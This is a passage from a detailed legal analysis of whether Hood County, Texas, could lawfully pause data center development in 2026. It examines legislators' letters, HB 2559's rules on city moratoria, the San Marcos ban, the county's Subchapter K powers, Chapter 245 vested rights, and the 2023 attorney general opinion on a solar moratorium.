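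Fear of litigation can't fully explain the vote against the moratorium, however. In March commissioners voted 3–2 to revoke their approval of Fort Spunky's concept plan, even though Massingill warned that they were "all in for litigation". At least one of the three who had opposed the moratorium must have voted to revoke. The most likely reason for the difference is that the county already had a process for reviewing concept plans, while its attorney had told it that a moratorium was beyond its powers.

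The letter probably reinforced a majority that already existed. The main uncertainty is Wilson, whose view before Mills read the letter aloud is unknown. If the letter did lose the moratorium its third vote, that vote was most likely Wilson's. Commissioners also held several closed sessions during the day, and what they said there is not public.

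## The senator's letter and the 2025 law on city moratoria

Bettencourt and Patterson gave their letter to Paxton the subject line "Proposed Illegal County Moratorium on Development", the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. They relied mainly on the rule the Texas Supreme Court applied in the Boerne case, that a county has only the powers the constitution or a statute grants it. In a passage that Funderburk quotes, they described counties as subdivisions of the state with "statutorily prescribed, limited powers". They argued that those powers do not include halting development, and cited a 2023 attorney general opinion on a solar moratorium in another county. They also drew an inference from House Bill 2559, the 2025 law on city moratoriums, which Patterson wrote and Bettencourt sponsored in the Senate.

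### What the letter threatened

The two legislators encouraged Paxton's office "to investigate counties that implement such a moratorium and explore any necessary legal actions". Holding a hearing on a moratorium did not meet that description, so the request never applied to Hood County, which voted its moratorium down.

Later reports confused Bettencourt's request with Slawson's. Ma (2026), in *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*, wrote that Bettencourt had requested a formal opinion from the attorney general about counties' power to pass moratoria. Slawson requested the opinion, while Bettencourt requested an investigation. An opinion answers a legal question and is not binding, but an investigation can lead to a lawsuit.

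The letter was not a lawsuit or an order, and Paxton was free to ignore it. If the county had adopted the pause and Paxton had sued, the most likely early result was a temporary injunction, which *State v. Hollins* makes easier for the state to get. The county would then have been paying lawyers to defend a pause it could not enforce, and the six months might have run out before trial.

Bettencourt and Patterson also threatened new legislation in the letter. They wrote that the Senate Committee on Local Government would be "closely monitoring these situations", Texas Scorecard reported, and if necessary would consider bills to clarify the limits of county jurisdiction and create "effective remedies for private parties" harmed by a county's acts beyond its legal authority. The news reports don't specify the remedies. Damages are an obvious candidate, since a court order lifting a moratorium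 does not compensate a developer for the delay.

This second threat was weak for Hood County because the pause would have ended by August 2026 and the legislature's next regular session was in January 2027. A new remedy could have helped a developer there only if the governor had called a special session or lawmakers had made the remedy retroactive. Counties planning a later or longer moratorium had more reason to worry.

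### Bettencourt's account of the letter

Bettencourt said his office began drafting the letter weeks earlier because of talk in several counties, and had no contact with Hood County's commissioners before the vote. He told KERA News that the letter was preventive, and said his job as committee chair was to "keep people out of trouble before they get into it".

That is a good reason to warn a county, but it doesn't explain why the senator addressed his letter to Paxton and published it on the day of the vote. The hearing had been on the calendar for four weeks. A letter to the commissioners in January would have given them time to get advice on his argument, and their attorney already agreed with him.

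A public letter could, however, reach the other counties Bettencourt had heard about. Later in February, commissioners in Hays County, between Austin and San Antonio, backed off their own proposed pause. Commissioner Walt Smith warned that the county would be sued over the draft and lose, according to The Real Deal's *Hays County backs off data center pause* (2026), which mentions Bettencourt's request to Paxton as background. The letter did not deter Van Zandt County's commissioners, who unanimously approved a moratorium on solar, wind and battery storage projects soon after the Hood County vote, Texas Scorecard reported.

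### What House Bill 2559 requires of a city

*An Act relating to the imposition by a municipality of a moratorium* applies only to cities and never mentions counties. It amends sections 212.134 and 212.1362 of the Local Government Code, which cover how a city adopts a moratorium and when the moratorium expires. It also repeals section 212.136 and two subsections of 212.134. The Texas House passed it 127–17 in April 2025 and the Senate 26–5 in May, and it took effect on September 1.

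A city that wants to pause development must now:

1. publish a newspaper notice at least 30 days before a hearing, and send notice by certified mail to anyone who has formally asked for it within the previous two years;
2. hold two public hearings at least 30 days apart;
3. begin reading the ordinance within 12 days of the second hearing, and read it at least twice, with at least 28 days between readings;
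4. pass it on the final reading with the votes of three-fourths of all council members, not just those present.

If the council misses its deadline, it may not adopt the ordinance. The process takes at least 88 days from the first notice, even if the council holds the second hearing and the first reading on the same day. The City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026) gives a similar estimate of about three months.

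Cities could act much faster under the old rules. A city had to publish notice only four days before a hearing, and its council decided within 12 days of the first hearing. More importantly, a temporary moratorium took effect automatically on the fifth business day after the notice, so developers had little time to rush in applications before the council voted. House Bill 2559 ended the automatic halt. Developers now have about three months' warning, which could defeat much of the purpose of a pause.

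A city's moratorium lasts 90 days. To extend it, the council must hold another hearing and adopt written findings that identify the problem, describe reasonable progress on it, set a definite length for the extension and summarize evidence that the city will solve the problem in that time. The moratorium may not exceed 180 days in total, including extensions.

The city must then wait two years before adopting another moratorium that addresses the same harm, affects the same type of property or covers the same area. A citywide moratorium on data centers would therefore prevent a citywide moratorium on warehouses for two years after it expired, even if the city's reasons for the two were unrelated.

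According to the Texas House analysis of the bill, the expiration rules previously covered only commercial property moratoriums that were not based on a shortage of essential public facilities. They now cover every moratorium on residential or commercial development. A city short of sewer capacity must start accepting applications again after 180 days, even if it has not added any.

Denton, a city near Hood County, took months to adopt a moratorium. Its council voted 4–3 in August 2026 to start the process (McPhate, 2026, *Denton moves toward data center moratorium; City Council weighs stricter development rules*). Adoption requires six votes on a seven-member council, so that majority would not have been enough. By December the council was unanimous and approved a 90-day pause (The Dallas Focal, 2026, *Denton Joins Growing North Texas Pushback with 90-Day Data Center Moratorium*).

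Fort Worth's council voted unanimously in August to begin the process for a data center moratorium, but the 90-day halt would not start until February 2027 (Lopez, 2026, *Data center moratorium takes first steps*). City leaders were still considering recommendations in November (Castillo and Freemon, 2026, *Fort Worth leaders receive data center recommendations that could lead to moratorium*).

Hood County's draft order needed three of five votes to pass and would have taken effect on the day of its hearing. The rules for city moratoria would have required four votes. The order could have lasted from February 10 to August 10, which is 181 days, one more than a city may impose even with an extension.

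### What the law's silence about counties means

Bettencourt and Patterson argued in the letter that the legislature left counties out of House Bill 2559 "because they lack the legal authority to directly or indirectly impose development moratoria" (quoted in Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?*). By this reasoning, if counties had the power, legislators would have limited it as they did for cities.

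This argument has some merit. Many larger Texas cities have home rule, meaning they govern themselves under their own charters and don't need a specific state grant for each power. Bettencourt told KERA News that the bill was aimed at moratoriums in these cities. Counties do need a grant, so a legislature that believed it had never given them the power to impose moratoriums would have had no reason to limit that power.

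If counties could impose moratoriums and House Bill 2559 did not restrict them, Fort Worth would need months of hearings and a three-fourths vote for a 90-day pause, while a rural county could stop development in one evening by a vote of 3–2. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that difference.

But there is a simpler explanation for the omission. The bill amended part of the code that already dealt only with city moratoriums, so it would have been about cities whatever its supporters thought of county power. Bettencourt's version of the bill, *S.B. No. 1882* (2025), has the same title and also concerns only municipalities. The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) is a single sentence that repeats the title and gives no reason for leaving counties out. The letter's explanation therefore rests on the two legislators' account, written nine months after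 the bill passed. They were well placed to know their own intentions, but 153 members of the two chambers voted for the bill, and those members may not have thought about counties at all.

Even if all of them had believed that counties lacked the power, that would not settle whether Hood County has it. A law that doesn't mention counties neither gives them a power nor takes away one that another statute grants. Subchapter K dates from 1999, and what it allows depends mainly on its own words. The provisions that House Bill 2559 lists as repealed are all in Chapter 212. Courts are generally reluctant to find that a later law repealed an earlier one without mentioning it, especially when the earlier one was written for a particular place.

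Bettencourt's letter goes too far when it says, according to the Dallas Observer, that "this type of action is not permissible under HB 2559." A county can't violate a procedure that applies only to cities. If a Hood County moratorium was illegal, it was because no statute authorized it, which would have been equally true before September 2025.

So House Bill 2559 adds little to the letter's main argument. Even without the bill, a county with no statute to cite would lose. Hood County can cite one, and the dispute is over how much that statute allows.

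In May, Bettencourt argued more broadly that the answer to whether counties have this power had always been "no", and that otherwise Texas would already have a "patchwork quilt in 254 counties" (Lee, 2026, *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*). The absence of earlier county moratoriums is some evidence that county officials generally thought they lacked the power. It is weaker evidence about Hood County, because a power that came from Subchapter K would belong to that county alone and could not create a patchwork of 254.

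### The replies from other legislators

Cook replied in a press release that he could not ignore people who felt unheard "as corporations pursue projects that could fundamentally alter the composition of Hood County", Texas Scorecard reported. He promised to propose measures on the rapid spread of data centers across Texas. In the reported parts of his statement, he didn't say whether the commissioners could have adopted the moratorium.

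Slawson made the legal case in her own letter to Paxton. She conceded that Bettencourt and Patterson were "technically correct" that commissioners cannot claim a power the constitution or a statute does not expressly give them. But she objected that they had overlooked Subchapter K, which "expressly" gives Hood County regulatory authority. She wrote that the legislature had taken this "extraordinary step" because protecting the watershed of Lake Granbury and the Brazos mattered to the whole state.

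She also called the 2023 opinion "inapplicable" to Hood County, and she had a reasonable basis for doing so. Mondaq's *Texas AG provides guidance on local efforts to curb solar development* notes that the opinion left open whether a county might use its "other regulatory powers".

Slawson's letter answers the claim that Hood County is like any other county. It doesn't show that the county may impose a moratorium, because the power to regulate development doesn't necessarily include the power to stop accepting applications. The county's lawyers also knew about the statute. The development lawyer whose advice Andrews cited had been hired specifically to guide the county on Subchapter K, KERA reported.

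Slawson asked for more than a favorable reading of the 1999 law. She hoped the legislature would provide "narrowly-tailored tools and guard rails", and wrote on social media the next day that local officials "need our help" in the 2027 session. Wes Virdell, a Republican representative from Brady, also supported giving local governments more tools, according to Texas Policy Research, a limited-government group that had recommended voting for House Bill 2559. These calls for new powers suggest that even the residents' allies were not relying on Subchapter K alone, though they don't prove that the existing powers were insufficient.

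All five legislators are Republicans. Their disagreement was partly over whether the party should put local control or a uniform business climate first.

### The San Marcos ban

San Marcos, the seat of Hays County, has zoning powers that Hood County lacks. On June 16, 2026, its council voted 4–3 to use them to prohibit data centers everywhere in the city. The council first added a definition of data centers to the development code so that the city could regulate them as a separate land use. The proposal then limited them to the heaviest industrial category and finally barred them from that category too, according to Deceleration's *Data center moratorium proposal squeaks forward in San Antonio*.

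An identical proposal had failed 3–4 in March. The June proposal passed after council member Lorenzo Gonzalez changed sides, saying that the promised benefits "remained speculative". Mayor Jane Hughson voted against it because she hoped the technology would improve and wanted to keep the option open, The University Star reported.

Ma calls San Marcos the first Texas city to ban data centers. That may be wrong, because the Dallas Observer reported in February that Weatherford, west of Fort Worth, had banned them within its limits in January.

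Bettencourt told Ma that he planned to challenge the San Marcos ban, which he called a "de facto ban" that broke the 180-day limit in House Bill 2559. Land use experts disagreed because the city had changed its zoning and had not adopted a moratorium. The bill's text supports the experts, since it sets rules for moratoriums adopted under one part of Chapter 212, while a city's zoning power comes from Chapter 211.

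It is still strange that the council needed only four votes for a ban with no end date, when a 90-day pause would have taken six. Bettencourt could fairly say that this lets a city get around the limits on moratoriums. If so, the legislature would have to close the gap, since the 2025 law does not.

His other argument is harder to assess because it relies on House Bill 2127, a 2023 law that opponents call the "Death Star" because it prevents local governments from regulating in several fields that state law already covers. Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ma that courts could "theoretically" uphold the ban if it fits the city's long-range plan, but that the 2023 law complicates matters. Council members said nobody had yet tested that law in court. In slides for Texas city attorneys, Longley and Martin (2026) reported that efforts in 2025 to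 let the attorney general enforce the law and to add new penalties had failed. They expected another attempt to expand it in 2027.

Other cities have been more cautious. Lockhart limited data centers to heavy industrial land, which confines them to two areas, and Kerrville requires developers to disclose their cooling systems and water use. Officials in both places told Ma that an outright ban was more likely to bring a legal fight.

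The San Marcos ban was still in place in late August, according to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*. By early December 2026, there were no news reports of a lawsuit against it, state action or a repeal, despite Bettencourt's prediction. This is only weak evidence that the ban is legal, because no developer had a pending proposal for a data center inside the city when the council voted, so nobody had an obvious project to sue over. The nearest proposals were in unincorporated Hays County, where the ban does not apply.

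## What the Hood County statute allows

Subchapter K of the Texas Legislature's *Local Government Code Chapter 231. County Zoning Authority* took effect on June 18, 1999. Its eleven short sections, numbered 231.221 to 231.231, apply only to the unincorporated parts of Hood County. If Hood County has a power to pause development that other Texas counties lack, it must come from these sections.

The statute opens with the legislature's findings that all of Hood County lies in the watershed of Lake Granbury and the Brazos River, that people from every part of the state visit or will visit the area around them for recreation, and that the area's orderly development concerns the whole state. The legislature also found that without adequate development regulations, people will build there in ways that interfere with recreation and harm public health and safety. The statute then lists the purposes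 of the county's powers as promoting health, safety and general welfare, encouraging recreation, and "safeguarding and preventing the pollution of the state's rivers and lakes".

Much of this wording comes from older subchapters about resort areas such as Padre Island, where the legislature was worried about crowded buildings. For Hood County, it removed the reference to crowding and added one to the watershed. It also listed preventing pollution as a purpose, which the subchapters on Padre Island, Amistad, Lake Tawakoni and Falcon Lake do not. So legislators evidently had water in mind, as Slawson argued. But a statement of purpose explains why the legislature granted powers, and section 231.223 sets out what those powers are.

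That section lists eight subjects that the commissioners court "may regulate". The draft order gave the development commission seven of them, from lot coverage and building size to roads and wastewater. It left out the eighth, "drainage facilities and other required public facilities", which is strange because the county was worried about runoff from hundreds of acres of pavement.

Most of the remaining sections are about procedure. The county's rules must follow a county plan for growth and be coordinated with the plans of its cities. Commissioners may divide the unincorporated area into districts with different rules. To adopt or amend a rule, they must publish a newspaper notice more than 15 days before a public hearing, then approve the rule by a majority of the full court, which means three votes even if a member is absent. Anyone aggrieved by a rule may petition for a special exception,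 and the waivers in the draft order were a version of such an exception.

The penalties are small for a project worth billions of dollars. Breaking a rule is a misdemeanor with a fine of $500 to $1,000, and each day counts as a separate offense, so a data center that violated one rule every day for a year would owe at most $365,000. The Padre Island subchapter also lets a county sue to stop unlawful construction. Subchapter K has no matching provision, although commissioners may "adopt orders to enforce" it. The county's strongest means of enforcement is probably withholding a permit.

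Under Section 231.231, when a rule adopted under Subchapter K conflicts with another statute or local rule, the higher standard controls. A strict county drainage rule could therefore override a looser one, but the section doesn't add to the eight subjects on the list.

### The missing power over land use

Section 231.074, in the same chapter, lets counties regulate "the location and use of buildings and land" around certain lakes for commercial, industrial, residential or other purposes. Cities have much the same power through zoning.

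The legislature tightly limited the counties' version. The lake must hold more than one million acre-feet (an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep), a local public body must own at least part of it, and its construction must have ended after June 12, 1985. The county's rules extend only 5,000 feet from the shoreline, and local voters must first approve the arrangement.

Hood County's list has no item on use. The omission is hard to explain as an oversight, because nearly the same phrase on use appears in the subchapters on Padre Island, Amistad, and Lakes Tawakoni and Ray Roberts, which are all older than Subchapter K. The 1999 drafters copied "population density" word for word from those lists but left out use. In 2007 the legislature included the phrase on use again in a new subchapter for Falcon Lake.

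The provisions on districts differ in the same way. Within a district on Padre Island, a county may regulate the "erection, construction, reconstruction, alteration, repair, or use" of buildings and land. The Hood County provision only allows the rules to vary from one district to another. In the table of contents accompanying Public.Law's *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 231.221*, the Padre Island and Amistad sections are titled "Zoning Regulations Generally", while Hood County's is titled "Development Regulations Generally".

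Unlike the lake counties' powers, Hood County's cover all of its unincorporated land rather than a strip along the shore, and they required no local election. Perhaps legislators gave it a wider area in exchange for weaker powers, though the text doesn't give their reasons. Two years earlier, they had given the counties around Lake Somerville only a commission to study whether they needed zoning, with no power to zone.

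Under the general law on county subdivision rules, given in Public.Law's *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 232.101*, those rules may not regulate the use of a property, or the bulk, height or number of buildings on it, "unless otherwise authorized by state law". Subchapter K authorizes Hood County to regulate the size of buildings, a power most counties lack, but it does not authorize the county to regulate use.

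Hood County therefore can't ban data centers as such, but it could limit the size of every building or the share of every lot that a developer may pave, even if only data centers were large enough to be affected.

A listed limit that applies only to data centers is a harder case. Suppose the county let warehouses cover 60% of a lot and data centers only 30%. The county could argue that lot coverage is on the statute's list and that nothing in Subchapter K requires it to treat all buildings alike. The Padre Island subchapter, by contrast, requires uniform rules for each class of building within a district. A developer could answer that the limit regulates use, because two identical buildings would face different limits based on what goes on inside them. Texas Scorecard reported that commissioners adopted rules for data centers and attached power plants in March 2026, and those rules are open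 to this objection.

A rule plainly about water would be safer. According to Ezel's *TX GA-0648 July 23, 2008*, a summary of an attorney general opinion, the Texas Supreme Court held in *Quick v. City of Austin* that a water-quality ordinance limiting impervious cover (roofs, pavement and other surfaces that rain can't soak through) was not a zoning or subdivision regulation. The case is of limited help to Hood County because Austin is a home-rule city.

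The draft moratorium had the same weakness as a data center ban because it selected projects by type rather than size. A small factory would have had to wait, while a large shopping center might not have. A pause on all projects above a certain building size or paved area would have stayed closer to the statute.

### The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause don't need the word "moratorium" in the statute if they can show that it implies the power to impose one. Their argument starts from section 231.226, which expressly lets commissioners "establish or amend" development regulations. The legislature granted this power because it had found that the watershed would suffer without adequate rules. In the draft order, the Hood County Commissioners Court described the existing rules as inadequate for industrial development and demand for such development as "previously unanticipated".

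Under another Texas law, Chapter 245, a project is generally subject to the rules in force when its developer first applied. A developer who applies while the county is rewriting its rules can therefore avoid the new ones, and for longer than a few months. Subchapter K also requires the county to announce the hearing in a newspaper, which gives a developer who reads the notice more than two weeks to apply.

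Together, these points make a respectable argument for necessity. A power to amend the rules has little effect if everyone the amendment is meant to cover can file plans before it takes effect. Developers kept filing plans while the county debated and changed its rules, though this alone doesn't prove they were rushing to beat the changes.

The requirement that new rules follow a county plan for growth also helps supporters of a moratorium. If the existing plan was written without data centers in mind, the county arguably has to update it before it can write valid rules, which takes longer than publishing a newspaper notice. Supporters can also say that because one purpose of the law is "preventing" pollution, the legislature meant the county to act before the damage was done.

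### The case against

A limit on lot coverage restricts how much of the land a developer may build on, but a pause sets no limit on coverage, building size or anything else on the list. It stops the county from considering applications, even for projects that would satisfy any rule the county might later write. An opponent can fairly argue that a pause leaves the eight subjects unregulated for six months.

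The purpose clause can't easily supply the missing power, because Texas courts read county powers narrowly. In the Boerne case, even "general control over all roads" did not extend to a petition about roads. A judge taking the same approach would treat the watershed as a reason for the eight powers, not a source of a ninth. The draft order also refers to the county's "obligations" under Subchapter K, but nearly all of the grants use the word "may", and the firm duties are mostly procedural, such as holding hearings and following a plan. That makes it harder to argue that the county had to pause development to meet its obligations.

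Nor was a pause clearly indispensable. The statute lets the county change a rule after a little over two weeks' notice and one hearing, and commissioners did adopt new rules in March. The county could also turn down a harmful project under the rules it already had. The draft itself lists grounds on which the county would have to deny an application under the existing regulations, among them inadequate public facilities, harm to water quality, harm to neighboring land uses and danger to public safety. If those grounds are valid, the county didn't need a moratorium to protect the lake from a particular data center. (Some of them may not be. "Adjacent land uses" is no more on the statutory list than data centers are.)

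An earlier case suggests what can happen when a county's development powers are unclear. According to the Hill Country Alliance, a conservation group, *Elgin Bank v. Travis County* undermined counties' authority over even basic regulation of land development in some situations. Counties later gained new tools through legislation rather than a broader reading of the old statute. Texas Policy Research frames the Hood County question in roughly the same way, asking whether a county may impose a pause "without clear legislative authorization".

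The statute's text better supports the case against a moratorium. The argument about developers filing first is good, but it supports a much smaller pause than the county drafted. Commissioners might have been able to defend a halt of a few weeks, between the notice of a specific new rule and the vote on it, for projects that the rule would affect. The county's draft would instead have halted whole categories of business for six months while it worked out what the rules should be.

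### How Chapter 245 limits a pause

Chapter 245 would have made a moratorium less useful even if the county had the power to adopt one. The Texas Legislature's *Local Government Code Chapter 245. Issuance of Local Permits*, which covers counties as well as cities, requires an agency to judge an application only by the rules in force when the developer filed it. If a project needs several permits, the rules at the time of the first application govern all of them. If a developer filed a concept plan in December 2025, the rules from that month would therefore also apply to the site development plan and the final permit.

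This protection begins when the developer files something that gives the county "fair notice" of the project and the kind of permit the developer wants, even if the application is incomplete. Filing for a completeness check is enough. The draft order exempted only "complete" applications, so it offered developers less protection than the law already did. The county may have an incomplete application expire after 45 days, but only if it told the developer within ten business days what was missing and the developer failed to supply it.

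The old rules can apply to a project for years. If the developer makes no progress, the county may put an expiration date on the project, but no earlier than five years after the first application. A good-faith attempt to file for the next permit is enough to count as progress, as is spending 5% of the land's appraised value on roads, utilities and other development costs.

So a pause could do very little about projects already on file. Its main use would have been to keep new projects from qualifying for review under the old rules, and even that is doubtful because Chapter 245 counts an application as filed on the day the developer delivers it or sends it by certified mail. A developer whose concept plan the county returned unread in March could have used the postal receipt to argue in August that the old rules still applied.

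The county would have answered that the moratorium was one of the rules in force on the day of filing, and that it had applied that rule by sending the plan back. This argument might have worked if the moratorium was valid. But Chapter 245 recognizes only "properly adopted" requirements, so the developer would have had the better argument if the county lacked the power to impose a moratorium.

One exemption covers rules that prevent imminent injury or destruction of property, unless they affect lot coverage, building size or "the timing of a project". A moratorium affects timing, so it doesn't qualify. An exemption for "regulations for utility connections" looks more useful. Subchapter K lets Hood County set requirements for connecting to a central water or wastewater system, so the county could perhaps change those requirements even for projects already on file.

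The rule that stricter county standards prevail over other statutes probably doesn't let Subchapter K override Chapter 245. Chapter 245 determines which version of a rule applies, and it doesn't set a development standard that a county rule could exceed. The same legislature also passed both laws. Chapter 245 took effect on May 11, 1999, five weeks before Subchapter K, and its exemptions don't include Hood County.

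The county also can't rely on a July 2026 ruling in its favor to avoid Chapter 245. A district judge dismissed a suit by developers seeking automatic approval after 30 days, as KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026) reports. The county had argued that the projects were not "development plans" as defined in the law that sets the deadline. Chapter 245 has a broader definition. It counts as a permit any approval a developer must obtain to start or continue a project, which appears to include a concept plan. The developers have appealed. Texas Policy Research has urged lawmakers to clarify how Chapter 231, the subdivision rules and the vested rights law fit together.

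A developer who sues under Chapter 245 can get a court order but not damages. The county can't claim immunity from the suit, and a judge may order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees. For a small county defending a six-month pause, those fees could have been the main cost.

### A 500-acre data center with gas turbines

Suppose a company wants to build a data center on 500 acres of unincorporated land, with its own gas turbines for power. This is close to the Fort Spunky proposal, which Texas Scorecard reported also includes power generation.

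The county could plainly limit how much of the land the company develops. A 30% cap would leave the company 150 acres for buildings and pavement. The county could also limit the size of each building, but the company might respond by building more of them, and the number of buildings isn't on the list. The county could regulate the width and design of the roads, the size of the drainage ponds, and the location and construction of the water and wastewater facilities.

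The county could also require the company to connect to a central water system. This may be the strongest power on the list, because a project could not comply if no water supplier agreed to serve it. If the county adopted the requirement knowing that every supplier had refused, the company would argue that the requirement was really a ban.

The county could not reject the project simply for being a data center, or reserve the land for homes and ranches. It has no listed power to cap the project's electricity demand or to make the company use the grid instead of gas. Other agencies decide on air permits for the turbines and permits for the wells. The county's power over population density would be useless, since nobody would live on the site.

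Residents would probably care most about noise. Subchapter K includes "peace" among its purposes, but noise is not one of the eight subjects, and the county had already said that state law kept it from adopting further noise rules for the Bitcoin mine. The county might try to keep the turbines away from the nearest houses by requiring a setback, a minimum distance from the property line. Other subchapters let counties regulate "the size of yards, courts, and other open spaces", which would cover setbacks, but Hood County's does not. A cap on lot coverage would not keep the turbines away from the houses, because the company could leave 350 acres empty and still put the turbines next to the fence.

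Whether the county may regulate the height of the turbine stacks is uncertain for a similar reason. Hood County may regulate "the size of buildings". The equivalent power for Padre Island covers the "height, number of stories, and size of buildings and other structures", which suggests that height differs from size and that a stack is not a building. The county could reply that a taller building is a bigger one in ordinary English, but that argument applies only to buildings and wouldn't make an exhaust stack one.

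The date of the first filing matters just as much. If the company had delivered its concept plan the day before commissioners adopted the March rules, it could have insisted on the older rules, and a new 30% cap on lot coverage would not have applied to its 500 acres.

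## The 2023 state opinion on a solar moratorium

The Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) was the closest official guidance on county moratoriums before the Hood County vote. The six-page opinion answered a question from Franklin County, about two hours' drive east of Dallas. Angela Colmenero signed it on August 16, 2023, as provisional attorney general, because Paxton was awaiting an impeachment trial in the state Senate.

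### The Franklin County moratorium

Franklin County residents opposed solar farms because they didn't want developers to cut down trees, scrape away grassland and put up fences that block wildlife, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023). In 2022 they pressed their commissioners into imposing a 180-day moratorium on commercial solar development. The county attorney, Landon Ramsay, warned that the county could not enforce it. Minutes from October 2022 record his advice that such a moratorium was "beyond the scope of the authority of the court". The commissioners later rescinded it.

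Ramsay still sent the text of the moratorium to the attorney general's office on February 21, 2023. He asked whether adopting it "as written" would be a valid exercise of the commissioners' authority, and whether it would be enforceable. Colmenero called the moratorium "proposed" in her answer, which makes sense if the county no longer had one in force. The withdrawal left solar companies with little reason to challenge the moratorium in court, so her opinion is the main legal analysis of it.

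Part of the Franklin County text closely resembles Hood County's later draft. That part barred county staff from accepting, processing, approving or denying applications for a license, road permit or other approval related to a large solar facility. The Franklin County text also prohibited any person or company from starting to build or operate such a facility, or testing whether a site was suitable. Hood County's draft was narrower in that it would have worked through the county's own permit process, but it covered many more industries.

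### The reasoning

Colmenero began with the rule on express and implied powers from the *Boerne* and *Hollins* cases. She found no statute "specifically authorizing" a commissioners court to impose a moratorium on a solar facility, which ruled out an express power. She then turned to the statutes that the county's supporters had cited to see whether they implied one.

Most were in the Transportation Code. Counties may make and enforce rules for building and maintaining public roads, and an earlier attorney general had read this power to include requiring permits for access points onto county roads. Under the *Boerne* ruling, counties' "general control" over roads covers only public travel. Counties may regulate traffic on county roads and, if the state transportation department agrees, set load limits. A county judge may issue a 90-day permit for overweight vehicles, and the commissioners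 may require a bond to cover damage to the roads.

These powers do apply to solar developers, whose trucks have to obey the same rules as everyone else's. The Public Utility Commission, a state regulator, argued in a brief to the attorney general's office that a county could not block a solar facility that the commission had certified, but that the facility's owner would still have to follow traffic rules and weight limits.

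None of this lets a county decide whether a company may build a solar farm on private land. Colmenero concluded that a court would likely find that the moratorium exceeded the commissioners' authority if the county adopted it under its road powers and meant it to reach activity unrelated to roads. She did not decide whether the county could have paused only road permits.

The county's other argument was about health. Jerry Cooper, a Franklin County commissioner, had written to the attorney general's office that the county got its authority from section 121.003 of the Health and Safety Code, which allows a commissioners court to "enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health". But Colmenero pointed out that Texas courts have read "enforce" in other contexts to mean making people obey an existing law.

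Colmenero supported this reading by comparing the health statute with the Transportation Code, which lets counties "make and enforce" road rules. The health statute lets them only "enforce". Texas courts presume that the legislature knows how to grant a power when it wants to, so the omission of "make" suggests that counties cannot use the health statute to create new rules. She therefore concluded that a court would likely strike down a solar farm moratorium based on section 121.003 unless it sought to enforce a "specific, preexisting public health law".

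The reasoning on both statutes is persuasive. The health argument is the closer call, because "reasonably necessary" gives a county some room for judgment. But that phrase describes the laws a county may enforce, so the county still has to identify a law to enforce.

The analysis did not depend on how long the moratorium would last. Franklin County's 180 days were almost exactly the length of Hood County's proposed pause, and Colmenero never suggested that a shorter one would have been valid. This is a problem for anyone who defends a county moratorium mainly by arguing that it is temporary, because if a county has no power to stop construction, it can't do so for six months either.

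### The powers Colmenero did not consider

Colmenero limited her answer at the start. Because the county's materials and the briefs cited only the road and health provisions, she wrote, her office considered authority "under only these provisions" and not under a county's "other regulatory powers". She also declined to discuss the moratorium's claims about soil, wildlife habitat, wetlands and aquatic environments, since a full treatment was beyond the scope of an opinion. (She did mention that the legislature had just ordered a state study of how solar, wind and energy storage equipment affects the environment and watersheds.)

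Her footnote 3 bears more directly on Hood County. It explained that a moratorium usually means temporarily suspending an existing licensing, permitting or approval process, and noted that Ramsay had not said which county processes this one would suspend. As examples of laws that might create such processes, she cited the subdivision statutes and sections 231.001 to 231.283 of the Local Government Code, which she described as "giving some counties zoning authority". That range includes Subchapter K, the Hood County statute.

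The footnote cites nearly three hundred section numbers, including the eleven in Hood County's statute, but Colmenero did not name the county or interpret its statute. Her description also overstates Hood County's powers, which do not include regulating land use. Still, the footnote shows that her office knew some counties had more power over development than Franklin County was claiming, and that it did not decide what those counties could do.

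In the same footnote, Colmenero illustrated what a moratorium is by quoting the law on city moratoriums as it stood in 2023, which said that during a temporary moratorium a city "may stop accepting permits". Subchapter K contains nothing like this. An opponent of Hood County's pause could apply the presumption Colmenero used on the health statute and argue that lawmakers knew how to authorize a halt in applications and didn't do so in that subchapter.

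### The opinion as proof that no county may impose a moratorium

Many readers of the opinion left out its limits. The Texas Association of Counties' *Can a county adopt and enforce a moratorium regarding commercial solar projects?* (2024) answers "No" and cites the opinion. *Municipal Corner*, a digest from the law firm Lloyd Gosselink, likewise reports that Colmenero "ultimately determined" that commissioners lacked the authority. It accurately summarizes her treatment of the road and health statutes but omits her statement that she had considered nothing else.

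The opinion's conclusion gives some support to the broad reading. Colmenero wrote that her office was "unaware of" any state law allowing a county to adopt a moratorium that fully covered the siting, construction, operation and permitting of a solar facility, and that Ramsay had not pointed to one. That statement is not limited to the statutes Ramsay cited. But the association went further than the opinion when it said flatly that commissioners lack statutory authority. Colmenero's office had declined to look at a county's other powers, so it did not rule out the existence of such a law.

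The law firm Baker Botts read the opinion more carefully. In an analysis that Mondaq also published, the firm wrote that the attorney general's office "did not shut the door" on solar moratoriums, and that other counties could try to write rules more likely to survive a challenge. This may be too hopeful for most counties. Colmenero's opinion helps only a county that can rely on another statute, and most counties have very few powers over development.

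Bettencourt and Patterson applied the opinion most broadly, citing it in a letter arguing that counties in general cannot halt development. That claim goes beyond solar farms and beyond the statutes Colmenero had reviewed. The extension is sound for an ordinary county that wants to pause data centers using its road or health powers. Her reasoning on those powers wasn't specific to solar panels, and it would be strange if a county could use a traffic statute to stop a data center but not a solar farm. But the opinion can't prove the letter's claim for a county with its own development statute.

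The opinion also did not deter Van Zandt County's commissioners from including solar power in their February 2026 moratorium, which they adopted out of concern about Chinese-made equipment, Texas Scorecard reported.

### Whether the opinion is "inapplicable" to Hood County

Slawson had a point, because Colmenero had not analyzed Subchapter K, the statute on which Hood County (2026) based its draft order. We therefore can't infer how a court would rule on Hood County's moratorium from Colmenero's conclusion that a court would likely strike down Franklin County's.

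But "inapplicable" is too strong, because parts of the reasoning do carry over.

The rule about express and implied powers applies to every Texas county, as Slawson conceded. The observation that no statute specifically authorizes a moratorium also applies to every county, since Subchapter K doesn't mention one either. Hood County would have to rely on an implied power, as Franklin County did.

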